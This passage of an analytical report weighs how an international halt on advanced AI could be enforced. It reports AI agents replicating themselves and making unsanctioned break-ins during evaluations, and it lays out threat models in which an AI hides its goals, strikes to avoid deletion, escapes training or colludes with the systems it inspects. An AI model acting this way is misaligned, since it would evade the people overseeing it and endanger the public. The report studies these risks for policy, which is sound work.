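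These tasks are simplified, and the AI Security Institute uses imitations of services such as payment processors where it can. It claims only that a model that cannot do every part probably cannot replicate itself. A model that can do every part might still fail to replicate. If a system had a 60% chance of passing each of four independent stages, it would complete all four with probability 0.6⁴, or 13%. But if it could make 20 independent attempts, and nobody reacted to the failures, it would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once.

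Anthropic tested whether AI models could self-replicate on poorly protected household devices, such as smart ovens and cheap television boxes. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* summarises the results, published on 12 October 2026. Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters managed many of the steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and stronger models completed it, but only after the researchers removed some of the security obstacles. Anthropic expects such copies to spread slowly but to be hard to remove, because nobody could switch them all off from one place. If small models keep improving at their past rate, Anthropic thinks they could replicate without help by the end of 2026. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic warns small AI models may soon self-replicate on smart home devices*,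 Anthropic says no fully autonomous replicator exists yet.

A television box is far too weak to train a leading model, so this kind of replication would not by itself produce a superintelligence. But it would keep a model running on hardware that no chip register covers. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) distinguishes people who deliberately release a self-copying agent from agents that copy themselves on their own initiative. Governments could try to deter the people. According to the paper, even people with few resources may soon be able to release such an agent.

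### How automation shrinks a secret project

Inspectors hope to find secret projects partly through the people who work on them. If AI systems do more of the research, a project needs fewer people, and its organiser can choose only the most loyal.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and people still supervised the work. Also in September, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had an automated "research intern" that could complete well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the research priorities. Both companies benefit if investors think their systems are advanced, and each decided what to count, so these figures are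 better evidence that automation is increasing quickly than of the exact size of the increase.

Suppose, as before, that each employee of a secret project has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, and that the project would need 200 people without AI. The next table assumes that AI replaces staff in proportion to the share of the work it does. This overstates how many staff a violator could replace at present, because a system that "leads" a task still has human supervisors.

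| Share of the work done by AI | Staff needed | Chance that someone reports the project in a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 87% |
| 26% | 148 | 77% |
| 90% | 20 | 18% |
| 97.5% | 5 | 5% |

Automation at the level Anthropic claims would hardly protect a violator from exposure. The danger comes when AI does nearly all the work, because each further increase in automation then removes much of the remaining chance of exposure. A project with five members would also have fewer salaries to hide and would not need to recruit well-known researchers. It would still need chips for its experiments, so limits on hardware would still apply.

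In the Hugging Face investigation, three people used AI agents to read about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, using roughly $400,000 of computing. Wijk and colleagues say they could not have done a similar investigation in the time they had without AI. But the agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and the investigators think a reasonable human researcher would have avoided most of them. A secret project that relied on such agents would need fewer staff but might follow many false leads.

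### Why MIRI wants to stop before such systems exist

Scher and colleagues, at MIRI, designed their draft agreement to halt progress before anyone builds an AI that could automate AI research. They cite independent experts whose median forecasts for such automation range from 2028 to 2033. Once AI research is automated, AI systems might improve their successors rapidly, and better algorithms could make up for the limits on hardware.

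Their main reason for stopping early is that enforcement gets harder once a dangerous model exists. Before then, governments have to prevent only its training, which takes many chips and a long time. Afterward, they must also control every computer that could run it. If the model can do AI research, even running it in private could bring superintelligence closer.

The draft's own limits would not prevent this. The sixteen H100s that anyone could own without inspection would need years for a forbidden training run, but their combined memory could hold a finished model with a trillion parameters. Suppose that such a model performs 10¹¹ operations for each token, the word fragment in which models read and write, and that the chips reach a tenth of their peak speed. They could then produce

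16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.1 / 10¹¹ = 16,000 tokens a second,

enough for 800 copies writing 20 tokens a second each. The memory needed to keep track of so many tasks would reduce that number, perhaps by a lot. Even so, a group of chips too small for inspectors to bother with today could house a substantial research staff if the model were good enough.

Checks at the large declared sites would need to change too. Slow cables would not stop a dangerous model that was already trained. To distinguish forbidden research from ordinary programming, inspectors would have to examine users' requests and the model's answers, which is much more intrusive than counting chips.

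This is a strong argument for stopping early, but governments would have to know what counts as early. In 2025, Scher and colleagues doubted that existing models could do much to advance superintelligence. The models companies run may have come closer to automating research since then. If Anthropic's 26% is even roughly right, there is less reason for that doubt now, and an agreement signed today might need some control over the use of existing models from the start.

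### How far present systems are from evading a worldwide regime

Sceptics can accept these findings and still doubt that an AI could defeat a worldwide regime soon. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) rejects the word "rogue" as an unhelpful comparison with people that obscures other important issues. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls what AISI saw "genie behavior", presumably after stories in which a genie grants a wish in a way the wisher did not intend. On this view the agents were pursuing their assigned tasks, and the remedy is better limits. AISI has begun to set these by pausing its riskiest hacking tests, restricting internet access and introducing live monitoring, and by 1 October it could resume most of its evaluations, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*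 (2026).

An AI that wanted to evade the regime would face a much harder task than these agents did. It would have to obtain thousands of chips, either itself or by persuading someone else to do it, run them undetected for weeks or months, and train a working successor. The Hugging Face agents kept going for about five days, and the investigators never saw them fool the scoring system. Ordinary precautions also stopped several attacks. A human reviewer rejected the malicious code in AISI's case, and automatic security checks removed Claude's harmful package from a public software library after about an hour. SuanNi's *Can AI Go Rogue?* similarly summarizes METR's 2026 report on frontier AI risks as finding that agents can secretly start limited operations of their own, but that these do not survive a thorough investigation.

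That argument is persuasive about present systems, provided somebody investigates. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins until Anthropic told them. AISI's general security monitoring flagged the behaviour three days after it began. Delays of days or weeks might be acceptable if a violator needs months to train a model, but an agent that stole a trained model could copy it in a few hours.

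Low rates are also less reassuring as the number of agents grows. At a rate of six runs in 141,006, a million runs would include about 43 breaches. Anthropic believes the safeguards on its public models would have blocked this behaviour, so the rate in ordinary use should be lower, but companies run far more agents in ordinary use than in tests.

It is unclear whether newer models are safer. Anthropic's newest model was the one that stopped, but the AI Security Institute found in September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) expect that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Planned Obsolescence, whose author took part in the Hugging Face investigation, describes the attack as a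 major warning shot and possibly the last one, though this is a personal view.

The sceptics are probably right that people would be the main violators in the first years of a halt. If the halt kept AI close to its present level, that might remain true for a long time. Under a slower path such as Plan A, where legally permitted AI systems continue to improve, governments would have to plan for capable AI violators from the beginning.

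## Using AI systems to stop other AI systems

To stop everyone from building a dangerous AI, governments would need inspectors, penalties and probably force. Some people hope to avoid much of this by having aligned AI systems deal with the unaligned ones. Yann LeCun is one of them, according to *Why can't we just use a friendly AI to stop bad AIs?*, a short introductory article. The idea has three versions, which require very different amounts of power and trust:

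- A single guardian, stronger than any other AI, blocks all rivals. It might do so through a pivotal act, such as melting the world's AI chips, or by keeping watch permanently.
- Many defensive systems, owned by governments, companies and individuals, protect computers, public health and public debate well enough that no attacker can take over.
- AI systems help human inspectors find violations, and people decide how to respond.

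A guardian AI would replace a treaty. Distributed defence would let the world survive some failures of prevention, and AI help for inspectors would reduce the share of violations they miss.

### The guardian's dilemma

Developers have several ideas for making a powerful AI safer, but dynomight thinks many of them would leave it too weak to protect anyone from other AI systems.

| Restriction on the guardian | How an unrestricted rival defeats it |
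|---|---|
| Its abilities are limited | The rival outsmarts it |
| It follows orders but pursues no goals independently | The rival acts on its own initiative |
| It only answers questions | It could not even beat the rival at the video game StarCraft |
| It works in confinement, with little access to the outside world | It cannot stop the rival from stealing nuclear launch codes |

An effective guardian might therefore need control of weapons and permission to release viruses that counteract an engineered plague. Its makers would have to keep it safe by other means, such as supervision by a weaker AI or tools that let people follow its reasoning. If these measures made it slower or less capable, an unrestricted rival could still beat it. Dynomight sees three remaining options. The makers could order the guardian to stop anyone else from building an AI, by whatever means necessary. Otherwise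 they must hope that its lead is too large for anyone to close, or that making it safe doesn't make it less effective.

How long a guardian AI keeps its lead depends on how much its safety measures slow it down. If it starts L months ahead and the measures slow its progress by a fraction s, a rival advancing at full speed catches up after L/s months. With a six-month lead, that is 30 months for a 20% slowdown and 12 months for a 50% slowdown. This might be enough time for a pivotal act, but it would not let the guardian monitor rivals indefinitely.

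This calculation assumes that both systems have similar hardware. A guardian with a hundred times as many chips could be effective under heavier restrictions, but the surest way to preserve that advantage is to control who gets chips, which was the purpose of the treaty.

A pivotal act would also be slower and riskier if the guardian were only slightly ahead of other AI systems. It could not quickly destroy every chip, so it would have to sabotage other projects by hacking and then watch for new ones. A government with nuclear weapons might treat the sabotage as an act of war. If technology let whoever struck first win easily, the guardian could win easily too, but it would have to avoid killing people, a constraint that a hostile system would not have.

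### Byrnes's four reasons

In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes gave four reasons why powerful, well-behaved AI systems might fail to protect the world from bad ones. He doubted that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would overcome these problems.

Attack may be easier than defence. Nora Belrose disputed this in a comment on Byrnes's later essay, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023). She and Quintin Pope put the risk of extinction from AI at about 1%, excluding deliberate misuse. She argued that good people have kept bad ones more or less under control for millennia, and she weakly expects defenders to have the advantage because power tends to centralise. Another commenter replied that the conquistadors had overthrown civilisations roughly equal to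 their own, and put the odds at about 50–50. The history of policing is weak evidence because criminals cannot copy themselves and are rarely much cleverer than everyone else.

People may also not trust a good system enough to give it the powers it needs, though competition could change that. In *Four visions of Transformative AI success*, Byrnes expects people who let their AI systems make fast decisions without supervision to gain an advantage over those who don't, so human control might quickly disappear. He adds that people often imagine close supervision when they think about safety and superhuman speed when they think about competitiveness, but a system may be unable to have both.

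Byrnes is very pessimistic about people defending themselves with obedient AI helpers. He is less pessimistic about good systems that act independently, since they could invent technology and improve themselves without waiting for human approval. But he expects people would then lose their influence over the future within years, unless the systems chose to consult them.

His third reason is a shortage of resources. A commenter quoted in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale* suggests that society could assign its vast new AI workforce to problems such as attackers' advantage over defenders. This is a good reply if law-abiding owners hold most of the chips, as they do in Plan A's scenario. The owners would still have to notice the threat and divert their chips from profitable work in time.

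Byrnes's remaining reason is that defenders may need to keep bad systems from existing. His 2023 essay explains why such systems would appear even if controlling AI were technically easy. Someone determined to win a war or get rich may build an AI that pursues the same goal just as relentlessly. Others think it unethical to build only obedient AI, do not believe in the danger, or want to see what happens. A few would accept human extinction as the next step of evolution. A good AI does not remove any of these motives, so it would have to stop people from building such systems.

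Byrnes saw only three solutions, all extreme: forcibly preventing anyone from creating AGI, relying on friendly systems that do not submit to human correction, or building a massive defence after an AI catastrophe. He thought each was unlikely to happen, partly because responsible people would be reluctant to use their systems aggressively. In 2023 he still leaned towards pessimism but acknowledged a lot of uncertainty.

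### Many defenders instead of one

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is more optimistic about defence. *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025) criticises a scenario in which a superintelligence secretly infects almost everyone and kills most of them within hours. He objects that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly as they are. He argues that if the strongest AI could cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second-strongest could install air filters and virus sensors in buildings.

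His best-developed example is infectious disease. Cleaner air might reduce transmission fourfold, immediate warnings to infected people threefold and a stronger immune response 1.5-fold. Together that gives

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18.

Buterin estimates the total reduction at 10 to 20 times, perhaps more, and thinks it would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles. Epidemiologists commonly estimate that one measles case infects 12 to 18 people in a population without immunity. An 18-fold reduction would bring this down to one or fewer, so an outbreak would not grow, but a tenfold reduction would still leave it above one.

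The result also depends on how widely people adopt the measures. If only half of all infections would occur in buildings with cleaner air, that measure reduces transmission by a factor of 1.6 instead of 4. The combined reduction falls to a factor of 7.2, and a disease that would otherwise spread to 15 people per case would still spread to about two. An engineered virus might be worse. But Buterin's argument does not require a perfect defence, because he thinks a high chance of an attack partly failing would deter an AI that already held a powerful position.

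In cybersecurity, he expects attackers to gain at first if they alone have superhuman tools for finding flaws. Once developers have the same tools, they can find the flaws before releasing their software. His evidence for the long-term trend is a survey of error rates compiled by an AI research tool, and he admits that many experts are less hopeful. To protect people from persuasion, he would give them a personal AI that checks claims and warns of manipulation. It might be slightly less capable than the persuader, but people would have its help in resisting.

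These defences work only if the hostile AI does not already control the local authorities responsible for physical security, cannot disable everyone's defences at once by hacking, and has not convinced people that defence is unnecessary. Buterin's position is therefore stronger if several systems of similar ability exist than if one gets far ahead.

He wants society to "armor the sheep" rather than "hunt down all the wolves". This is sensible policy in any case, since clean air and secure software also protect people from ordinary diseases and criminals. But keeping many defenders close to the frontier means spreading AI capabilities, which also helps potential violators. If this made dangerous attempts five times as frequent, defences would have to cut each attempt's chance of success to less than a fifth before humanity was any safer. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt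 1* criticises the belief that defensive inventions alone will give defenders the advantage, and predicts that they will help in fewer areas than enthusiasts suppose.

Buterin supports prevention as well as resilience. He favours slowing the development of superintelligence, probably through a treaty on the most advanced hardware. The same secure hardware could protect defenders and help inspectors verify compliance with the treaty.

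### Where attackers have the advantage

*AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (Barten and Martin, 2025), a study posted on the LessWrong forum, compares attack and defence in more detail. It considers two ways an AI might take over. In one, the AI makes itself useful throughout the economy and government, conceals its goals, gains control of factories and strikes when it expects to win. In the other, a less capable AI attempts a "blitz" during or shortly after its development. It might attack power grids and banks, blackmail people or try to have a known pathogen made.

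An AI might attempt a blitz despite the risk of failure, because it expected its makers to delete it or because it overestimated its chances. The deterrence Buterin describes would affect such a system less than a patient one with a secure position to lose.

Barten and Martin propose three layers of protection: defences for particular fields, testing and monitoring of AI systems, and AI advice that helps officials make good decisions quickly. In their hypothetical example, a logistics AI passes its safety tests and then secretly spreads through a network. Monitors notice unusual encrypted traffic and heavy use of computing power, and officials isolate the AI in time. The example shows how the layers would work together, but it is not evidence that they would succeed.

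The study's estimates for individual fields are speculative, and Barten acknowledges that AI helped to write about half of the text.

| Field | Balance today | What AI could add to attack | What AI could add to defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Strongly favours attack | Rapid design of new pathogens | Faster detection, vaccines that spread between people |
| Hacking | Moderately favours attack | Automated discovery of flaws, self-copying | Proofs that code is correct, automatic repairs |
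| Mass persuasion | Unclear, perhaps favours attack | Propaganda on a huge scale | Checking of claims and sources |
| Persuasion of individuals | Unclear | Arguments tailored to a person's weaknesses | Personal advisers that detect manipulation |
| Physical attack | Depends on the situation | New weapons, more capable drones | Surveillance, stronger infrastructure |
| Economic power | Uncertain | Legal and illegal income | Aligned systems that occupy legal markets first |

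### Testing the "single domain theorem"

Layers of defence help only if an attacker has to get through several of them. According to Barten and Martin's "single domain theorem", the whole defence fails if an attacker can win in one field and that victory is enough for a takeover. Their example is an AI that escapes from training, persuades someone to copy it to a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon and threatens to do so again.

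Suppose an attacker has an independent 5% chance of victory in each of five fields. If it must win in all five, its chance is about one in three million. If any single victory is enough, its chance is

1 − 0.95⁵ = 23%.

The theorem is true almost by definition, because a victory sufficient for takeover is one that no other defence can undo. It applies only if there is a field in which a single victory would be enough and could not be reversed. If hackers cause a blackout, engineers can usually restore the power. If defenders could reverse 80% of the attacker's victories in the example above, the chance of a lasting one would fall from 23% to about 5%.

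Biology is the most worrying candidate, since nobody can reverse a plague that has killed nearly everyone. But an AI that depended on people to run power stations would soon lose its electricity. It would first need robots and factories, which means winning in a second field. This obstacle would not stop an AI indifferent to its own survival, or a patient one that already controlled automated industry. The theorem therefore seems more dangerous for defenders in the patient scenario than in most versions of the blitz. Lawfare's review of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says the book leaves questions unsettled, including whether a misaligned AI would succeed.

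Even if defence eventually prevails in every field, it may come too late. Scher and colleagues at MIRI expect attackers to have a temporary advantage first. If there were ten such periods, each with a 2% chance of catastrophe, humanity would have an 82% chance of surviving them all. In biology the attackers' advantage might be permanent, because infecting people may be inherently easier than curing them. Seth Herd, commenting on Barten and Martin's study, thinks such defences could work against human-level AI for months or years, but not against a superintelligence that can invent new strategies. On that view, they could allow time for a treaty but could not replace one for long.

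### What the law allows a defender

An attacking AI can steal money, break into data centres and bribe people. An aligned defender has to respect the law, because its owners are liable for what it does. But it has lawful access to money and staff, and the authorities can cooperate with it. Barten and Martin compare five legal forms a defender could take.

| Legal form | What it could do | Main limit |
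|---|---|---|
| Private security company | Protect its clients' systems | Few rights outside those systems |
| Police | Stop lawbreakers within a country | Must wait for a crime on its own territory |
| Army | Act against foreign threats | The law of war, and the risk of starting one |
| Security service | Act secretly at home or abroad | Escalation if another state discovers it |
| Sovereign | Whatever the constitution permits | May need its own democratic mandate |

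If a hostile AI could gain power by persuasion alone, without breaking any law, police could not intervene. Its owner might also support it or consider it harmless. Governments could pass laws that give defensive AI wider powers, but these laws could be dangerous, and hard to pass unless the public understood the threat.

Governments with enough political support can already stop an AI project before it produces anything dangerous, and they don't need AI to do so. Without that support, a law-abiding AI could not stop the project either. Barten and Martin conclude that aligned AI does not remove the need for political consent at this stage. A guardian AI could carry out a pivotal act only if governments authorised it or if it broke the law.

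### What would make a guardian legitimate

An AI guardian meant to stop every dangerous project would need authority to act in foreign countries, over the objections of project owners and before anyone was harmed. Someone would have to define what counted as dangerous, hear appeals when the guardian made a mistake, and decide when to replace it. Other governments, especially those with nuclear weapons, would also have to accept its decisions.

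Whether the guardian should obey people would be just as contentious. If it obeyed a government or company, whoever gave the orders could use it against opponents, but if it refused human correction, nobody could fix a mistake in its goals. Byrnes calls the values of such independent systems a single point of failure, and adds that most people presumably don't want to hand them the future. Buterin fears that one dominant AI, especially one closely tied to the armed forces, would eliminate the countermeasures people would need if it turned out to be misaligned.

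A country that deployed a guardian AI without asking other countries would have trouble convincing them that it was not trying to conquer them. If it did ask, governments would first have to negotiate what would amount to a treaty, covering who may build AI, what the guardian may do and how they would share control of it. A trusted guardian might make that treaty much easier to enforce.

### AI systems as assistants to inspectors

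AI that only helps inspectors needs much less authority. It could compare chip records, search satellite images or review a company's code without being able to shut anything down. Barten and Martin also suggest AI tools for watching other AI systems, forecasting dangers and finding terms that rival governments could accept. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack already relied on AI in a similar way, although the AI made mistakes.

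Recall the calculation in which five independent methods each have a 20% chance of finding a secret project within a year. If AI raised each method's chance to 30%, the combined chance would rise from 67% to

1 − 0.7⁵ = 83%.

This gain could disappear if inspectors used the same AI for every method, because a violator who learned to deceive it could then evade all five. Rival governments would also distrust an AI that only one of them had built. They might each run their own AI on the same evidence and send people to investigate when the results differed.

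An assistant would also have to avoid colluding with the systems it inspected. Barten and Martin recommend guarding the communication channels between AI systems or finding ways to make them less able to collude, but nobody has shown that either would work against highly capable systems. A complete halt to AI development would reduce this danger by limiting how capable permitted AI systems became. But inspectors would then have only existing models, while a secret project might keep improving its own.

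## How technical progress weakens the controls

As training methods improve and chips get cheaper, a fixed limit on training gets weaker even if everyone obeys it. Estimates of how long the controls could last range from less than two years to several decades.

### The arithmetic of a fixed limit

Suppose that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor f each year. If a model takes C₀ FLOP to train today, an equally capable one will take

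C = C₀ / fᵗ

after t years. A hundredfold fall, from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP, therefore takes ln 100 / ln f years. In the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, these are the thresholds for forbidden and reportable runs. After a hundredfold fall, the owner of 16 H100s could produce in 18 days, without telling anyone, a model that today would require the largest legal run.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) give the best-known estimate of f in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They fitted a formula to the results of about 230 models from 2012 to 2023. The formula relates a model's prediction errors to its number of parameters and the amount of text it was trained on, with both becoming more effective each year as methods improve. They found that the computation needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, which means it fell nearly threefold each year.

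MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, estimates how fast the computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability fell from 2023 to 2025. For each of several levels on an index of general ability, Scher found the models that reached it with less computation than any earlier model, and fitted a line to these records. The computation needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average of the lines. His overall guess is 20-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200.

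Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects these and other estimates, including a main result of 6 from a 2025 study. The article also gives its own guess of about 10, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

| Fall in computation needed per year | Source | Time until 10²² FLOP does the work of 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 2025 study cited by Epoch AI | 2.6 years |
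| 10-fold | Guess by Epoch AI's author | 2.0 years |
| 16-fold | Scher, median | 1.7 years |
| 60-fold | Scher, weighted average | 1.1 years |

Even the threefold figure is uncertain. Using newer data, Epoch AI gives a 95% range of 1.5-fold to 64-fold, so the time could be anywhere from 1.1 to 11 years.

### Why the estimates differ

Ho and colleagues studied only pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns to predict text. Scher's figures also include improvements in later training, such as teaching a model to reason through a problem before answering.

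Scher's method is also sensitive to individual models. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic called it unreliable because its results ranged from about 2 to about 30,000 across different levels of ability. The critic first blamed two models that had used a lot of computation for their ability. When Scher removed them, the median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell to 44, and the critic withdrew that explanation.

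Two other objections remain. Developers may tune newer models to the tests, and reasoning models use more computation on each question, which the training total does not include. Even so, the critic predicted that the training computation needed to reach one level of ability would fall 13-fold over the following year, not far from Scher's figure of 20-fold.

More importantly for preventing superintelligence, Scher measured catching up, meaning how quickly developers become able to reproduce an existing ability with little computation. They can do this through distillation, which uses a large model to train a smaller one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's abilities and took 3% of the computation. Distillation does not help a developer go beyond the original. Nobody has a superintelligence to copy, so the rate of progress at the frontier matters more for now, and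 it may well be slower. But if one project built a dangerous system and others obtained it or its outputs, the rate of catching up would determine how soon many groups could make their own.

Some of the measured progress may also depend on training larger models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compares transformers with an older kind of network in small experiments. According to Epoch AI, the modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the older network at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolating to 10²³ FLOP gives a factor of more than 20,000. On this account, the industry gained much of its efficiency by applying a few old inventions at a larger scale, and a limit on training would stop further gains of this kind.

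The same results imply a fall of about 2.2-fold a year at 10²³ FLOP, so a fixed limit would last 5.7 years instead of 4.2. But the extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude, and the experiments did not test improvements in data, which a writer for Epoch AI suspects explain most of the recent progress.

### How far a research ban could slow the fall

A research ban would have to slow these improvements for as long as the limit lasted. Under the earlier assumptions, removing 90% of research effort would slow progress by a factor of three to ten.

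| Fall per year without a ban | No ban | Half speed | One-third speed | One-tenth speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 8.4 years | 13 years | 42 years |
| 10-fold | 2.0 years | 4.0 years | 6.0 years | 20 years |
| 20-fold | 1.5 years | 3.1 years | 4.6 years | 15 years |

The table shows how long it would take before 10²² FLOP can achieve what now takes 10²⁴. A strict ban could extend the useful life of a limit from a few years to a few decades, while a leaky ban would add only a few years. If recent progress is as fast as Scher thinks, even a threefold slowdown would not keep a fixed limit effective for five years.

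In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's Plan A, one participant doubted that regulators could slow progress more than twofold. They imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about new training data that turns out to make its model smarter. India's regulator has approved it, and the American agency is busy with complaints about biased models and an ocean data centre that harms fish. Competitors copy the method before any government objects. This is a fair warning about Plan A, because officials would have to judge a constant flow of permitted research. A general ban would give them fewer projects to judge, but it would still depend on overworked agencies noticing small improvements.

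### Jumps, scattered sites and cheaper chips

A steady rate also hides sudden advances. The transformer cut the compute needed roughly sevenfold. If inspectors kept the legal limit a hundred times below the point of danger, one such invention would reduce that margin to about 14-fold, a second would reduce it to about twofold, and a third would eliminate it. Gundlach's results suggest that the transformer's advantage is far more than sevenfold at the size of today's leading models. If so, one similar invention could eliminate the whole margin.

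In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a defender of the plan replies that designs that need far less computation than the leading models have rarely appeared. The defender would worry more if Plan A gave people new reasons or resources to find them. The historical record supports the claim that such designs are rare, but it comes from a period when nobody had to work with little computation. Under a limit on computation, anyone who wanted to violate the rules could make progress only with methods that need little of it.

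AI methods other than deep learning (the training of large neural networks) would be the hardest to control by restricting chips. A participant in the AI Futures Project's discussion favours limits on computing partly because some theoretical researchers, whose work the participant considers safer, need very little of it. For the same reason, the limits would not restrain a theorist with a dangerous idea, at least until somebody tried to build it. Another participant argued that about 90% of progress in methods depends on scale, which would make a small group's discovery of superintelligence unlikely, but there is no evidence about methods that do not exist yet.

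Training across scattered sites would also weaken the controls. Researchers are looking for methods that let each site work alone for longer and exchange less data. If these worked well, violators would be limited by the total number of chips they could combine, not by the size of any one site.

Scattered training would have to be extremely inefficient to be harmless. The 60 owners in the earlier example, with 16 H100s each, could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a month at full speed. If working over the internet cut their speed by 90%, they would need about ten months. It would have to cut their speed by more than 98% to make the run take five years, the time a single owner would need.

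Faster hardware adds to the effect of better methods. If a dollar buys twice as much computing every two years, as in the usual version of Moore's law, and better methods cut the computation needed to a third each year, the hardware cost of a given result falls about 4.2-fold a year. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. At that rate, hardware that could achieve the same result in the same time would cost $5,000 after a little over three years.

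Counting in H100-equivalents allows for faster chips, but home computers could eventually reach a fixed cap. If they now had a tenth of an H100's capacity and that capacity doubled every two years, they would reach the draft's cap of 16 H100-equivalents in about 15 years. Governments would then have to stop the sale of more powerful home computers or inspect people's homes.

More countries may also learn to make advanced chips. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander considers new chips easy to control because every important designer and factory is in the United States, China or a state dependent on one of them. That could change during a long agreement, since a country that wanted independence would have years to build its own industry. Large chip plants are hard to hide, so the likelier problem is a government that builds one openly and refuses inspection. Scher and colleagues expect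 the supply chain to become less concentrated the longer governments wait to reach an agreement.

### Gan's model of a shrinking response window

A pause may become harder to enforce even if nobody improves any methods. In November 2026 Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, published a model of two countries that stop developing more capable AI but keep installing chips. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calls one country the leader and the other the follower, which starts six months behind. If the follower secretly resumes, its speed is

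own research + δ × G,

where G is the gap in capability and δ is the share of the gap that it closes each month by learning from the leader. As the gap narrows, there is less left to learn, and the follower has to rely on its own research. With a constant research speed r, it catches up after

T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/r) months.

A larger r makes T shorter. In the full model, r also grows over time because computing capacity doubles every six months, which doubles research capacity every year. A follower that cheats at the start of the pause needs 12 months to catch the frozen leader. It needs 8.6 months if it waits a year before cheating, and 5.7 months if it waits two. The capability gap is the same in each case, but after two years the leader has less than half as much time to find the secret project and respond.

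Gan then asks when both governments would agree to such a pause and keep to it. In his example, a country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. It gets 3.2 if it advances secretly and its rival does not find out in time. If it is caught, the rival restarts development and the payoff is again 1.0. Monitoring produces findings at an average rate of m per month, so a project escapes for w months with probability e^(−mw). Cheating does not pay if

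3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5,

which requires mw to be at least 0.383. Each country also pays 27m for the monitoring and will not pay more than the 1.5 that it gains from cooperating, so m can be at most 0.056. Both conditions hold only if w is at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that level 18.9 months into the pause, and from then on at least one government would do better by refusing to pay.

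| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| A response takes two months to organise | 10.9 |
| Computing capacity doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing as the leader | Never holds |

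Matched safety research helps because it makes cooperation safer and so more valuable. The game applies only until month 31.8 of the proposed 36-month pause. After that, a cheat could no longer catch up before the leader restarted on schedule. This does not mean cooperation fails at that point.

These dates are illustrative. Gan took the follower's lag and catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgements and chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring himself. He writes that he has no evidence to guide the values he gives to survival and control. The growth of computing and the cost of monitoring affect the dates most, but the perceived danger also matters. When Gan replaced the example's risks with the scenario's, in which a race has an 80% chance of catastrophe, cooperation held only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would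 not restart even after catching the follower, so its threat to restart would deter nobody.

The dates also depend on the assumption that a follower that cheats gains a decisive advantage by catching up with the frozen leader. In the main example, the leader would still finish first after restarting. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would gain nothing by cheating, and the dates would not apply.

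The model's standard of success is also too weak for a danger that could kill everyone. At the minimum level of monitoring that deters cheating, a secret project would still have a 68% chance of not being detected in time. To reduce that to 10%, mw would have to be 2.3. With the most monitoring the governments would pay for, that would require a response window of 41 months, or 21 if monitoring cost half as much, but the window never exceeds 12 months. Governments that feared extinction might pay far more for monitoring, but they could not rely on a level that only makes cheating unprofitable.

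### Eighteen months, a decade or several decades

Plan A includes a five-year pause, from 2035 to 2040, during which countries keep building data centres. In Gan's main example, cooperation fails less than a third of the way through such a pause. Plan A's research transparency and inspections might make monitoring cheap enough to last longer, but its growing stock of chips would shorten the response window in his model.

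The supporters of Plan A also think time is limited. Larsen, one of its authors, wants development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year", according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander names two deadlines besides the decade or more that a secret project would need. Within a few decades, academic-grade hardware might be enough for dangerous AI. Anyone could then hide enough chips, and no agreement between distrustful states would work. The agreement might also collapse for political reasons, as the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran did. He concludes that governments should achieve what they want from the deal within a decade or two.

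Falling compute requirements could create a deadline of about ten years, as a calculation from a fictional figure illustrates. A commenter on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* recalls that in *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario, the leading company used 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP to create the superintelligent system Agent-5. If the compute required fell by a factor of three each year, 10²⁴ FLOP would be enough after 9.6 years.

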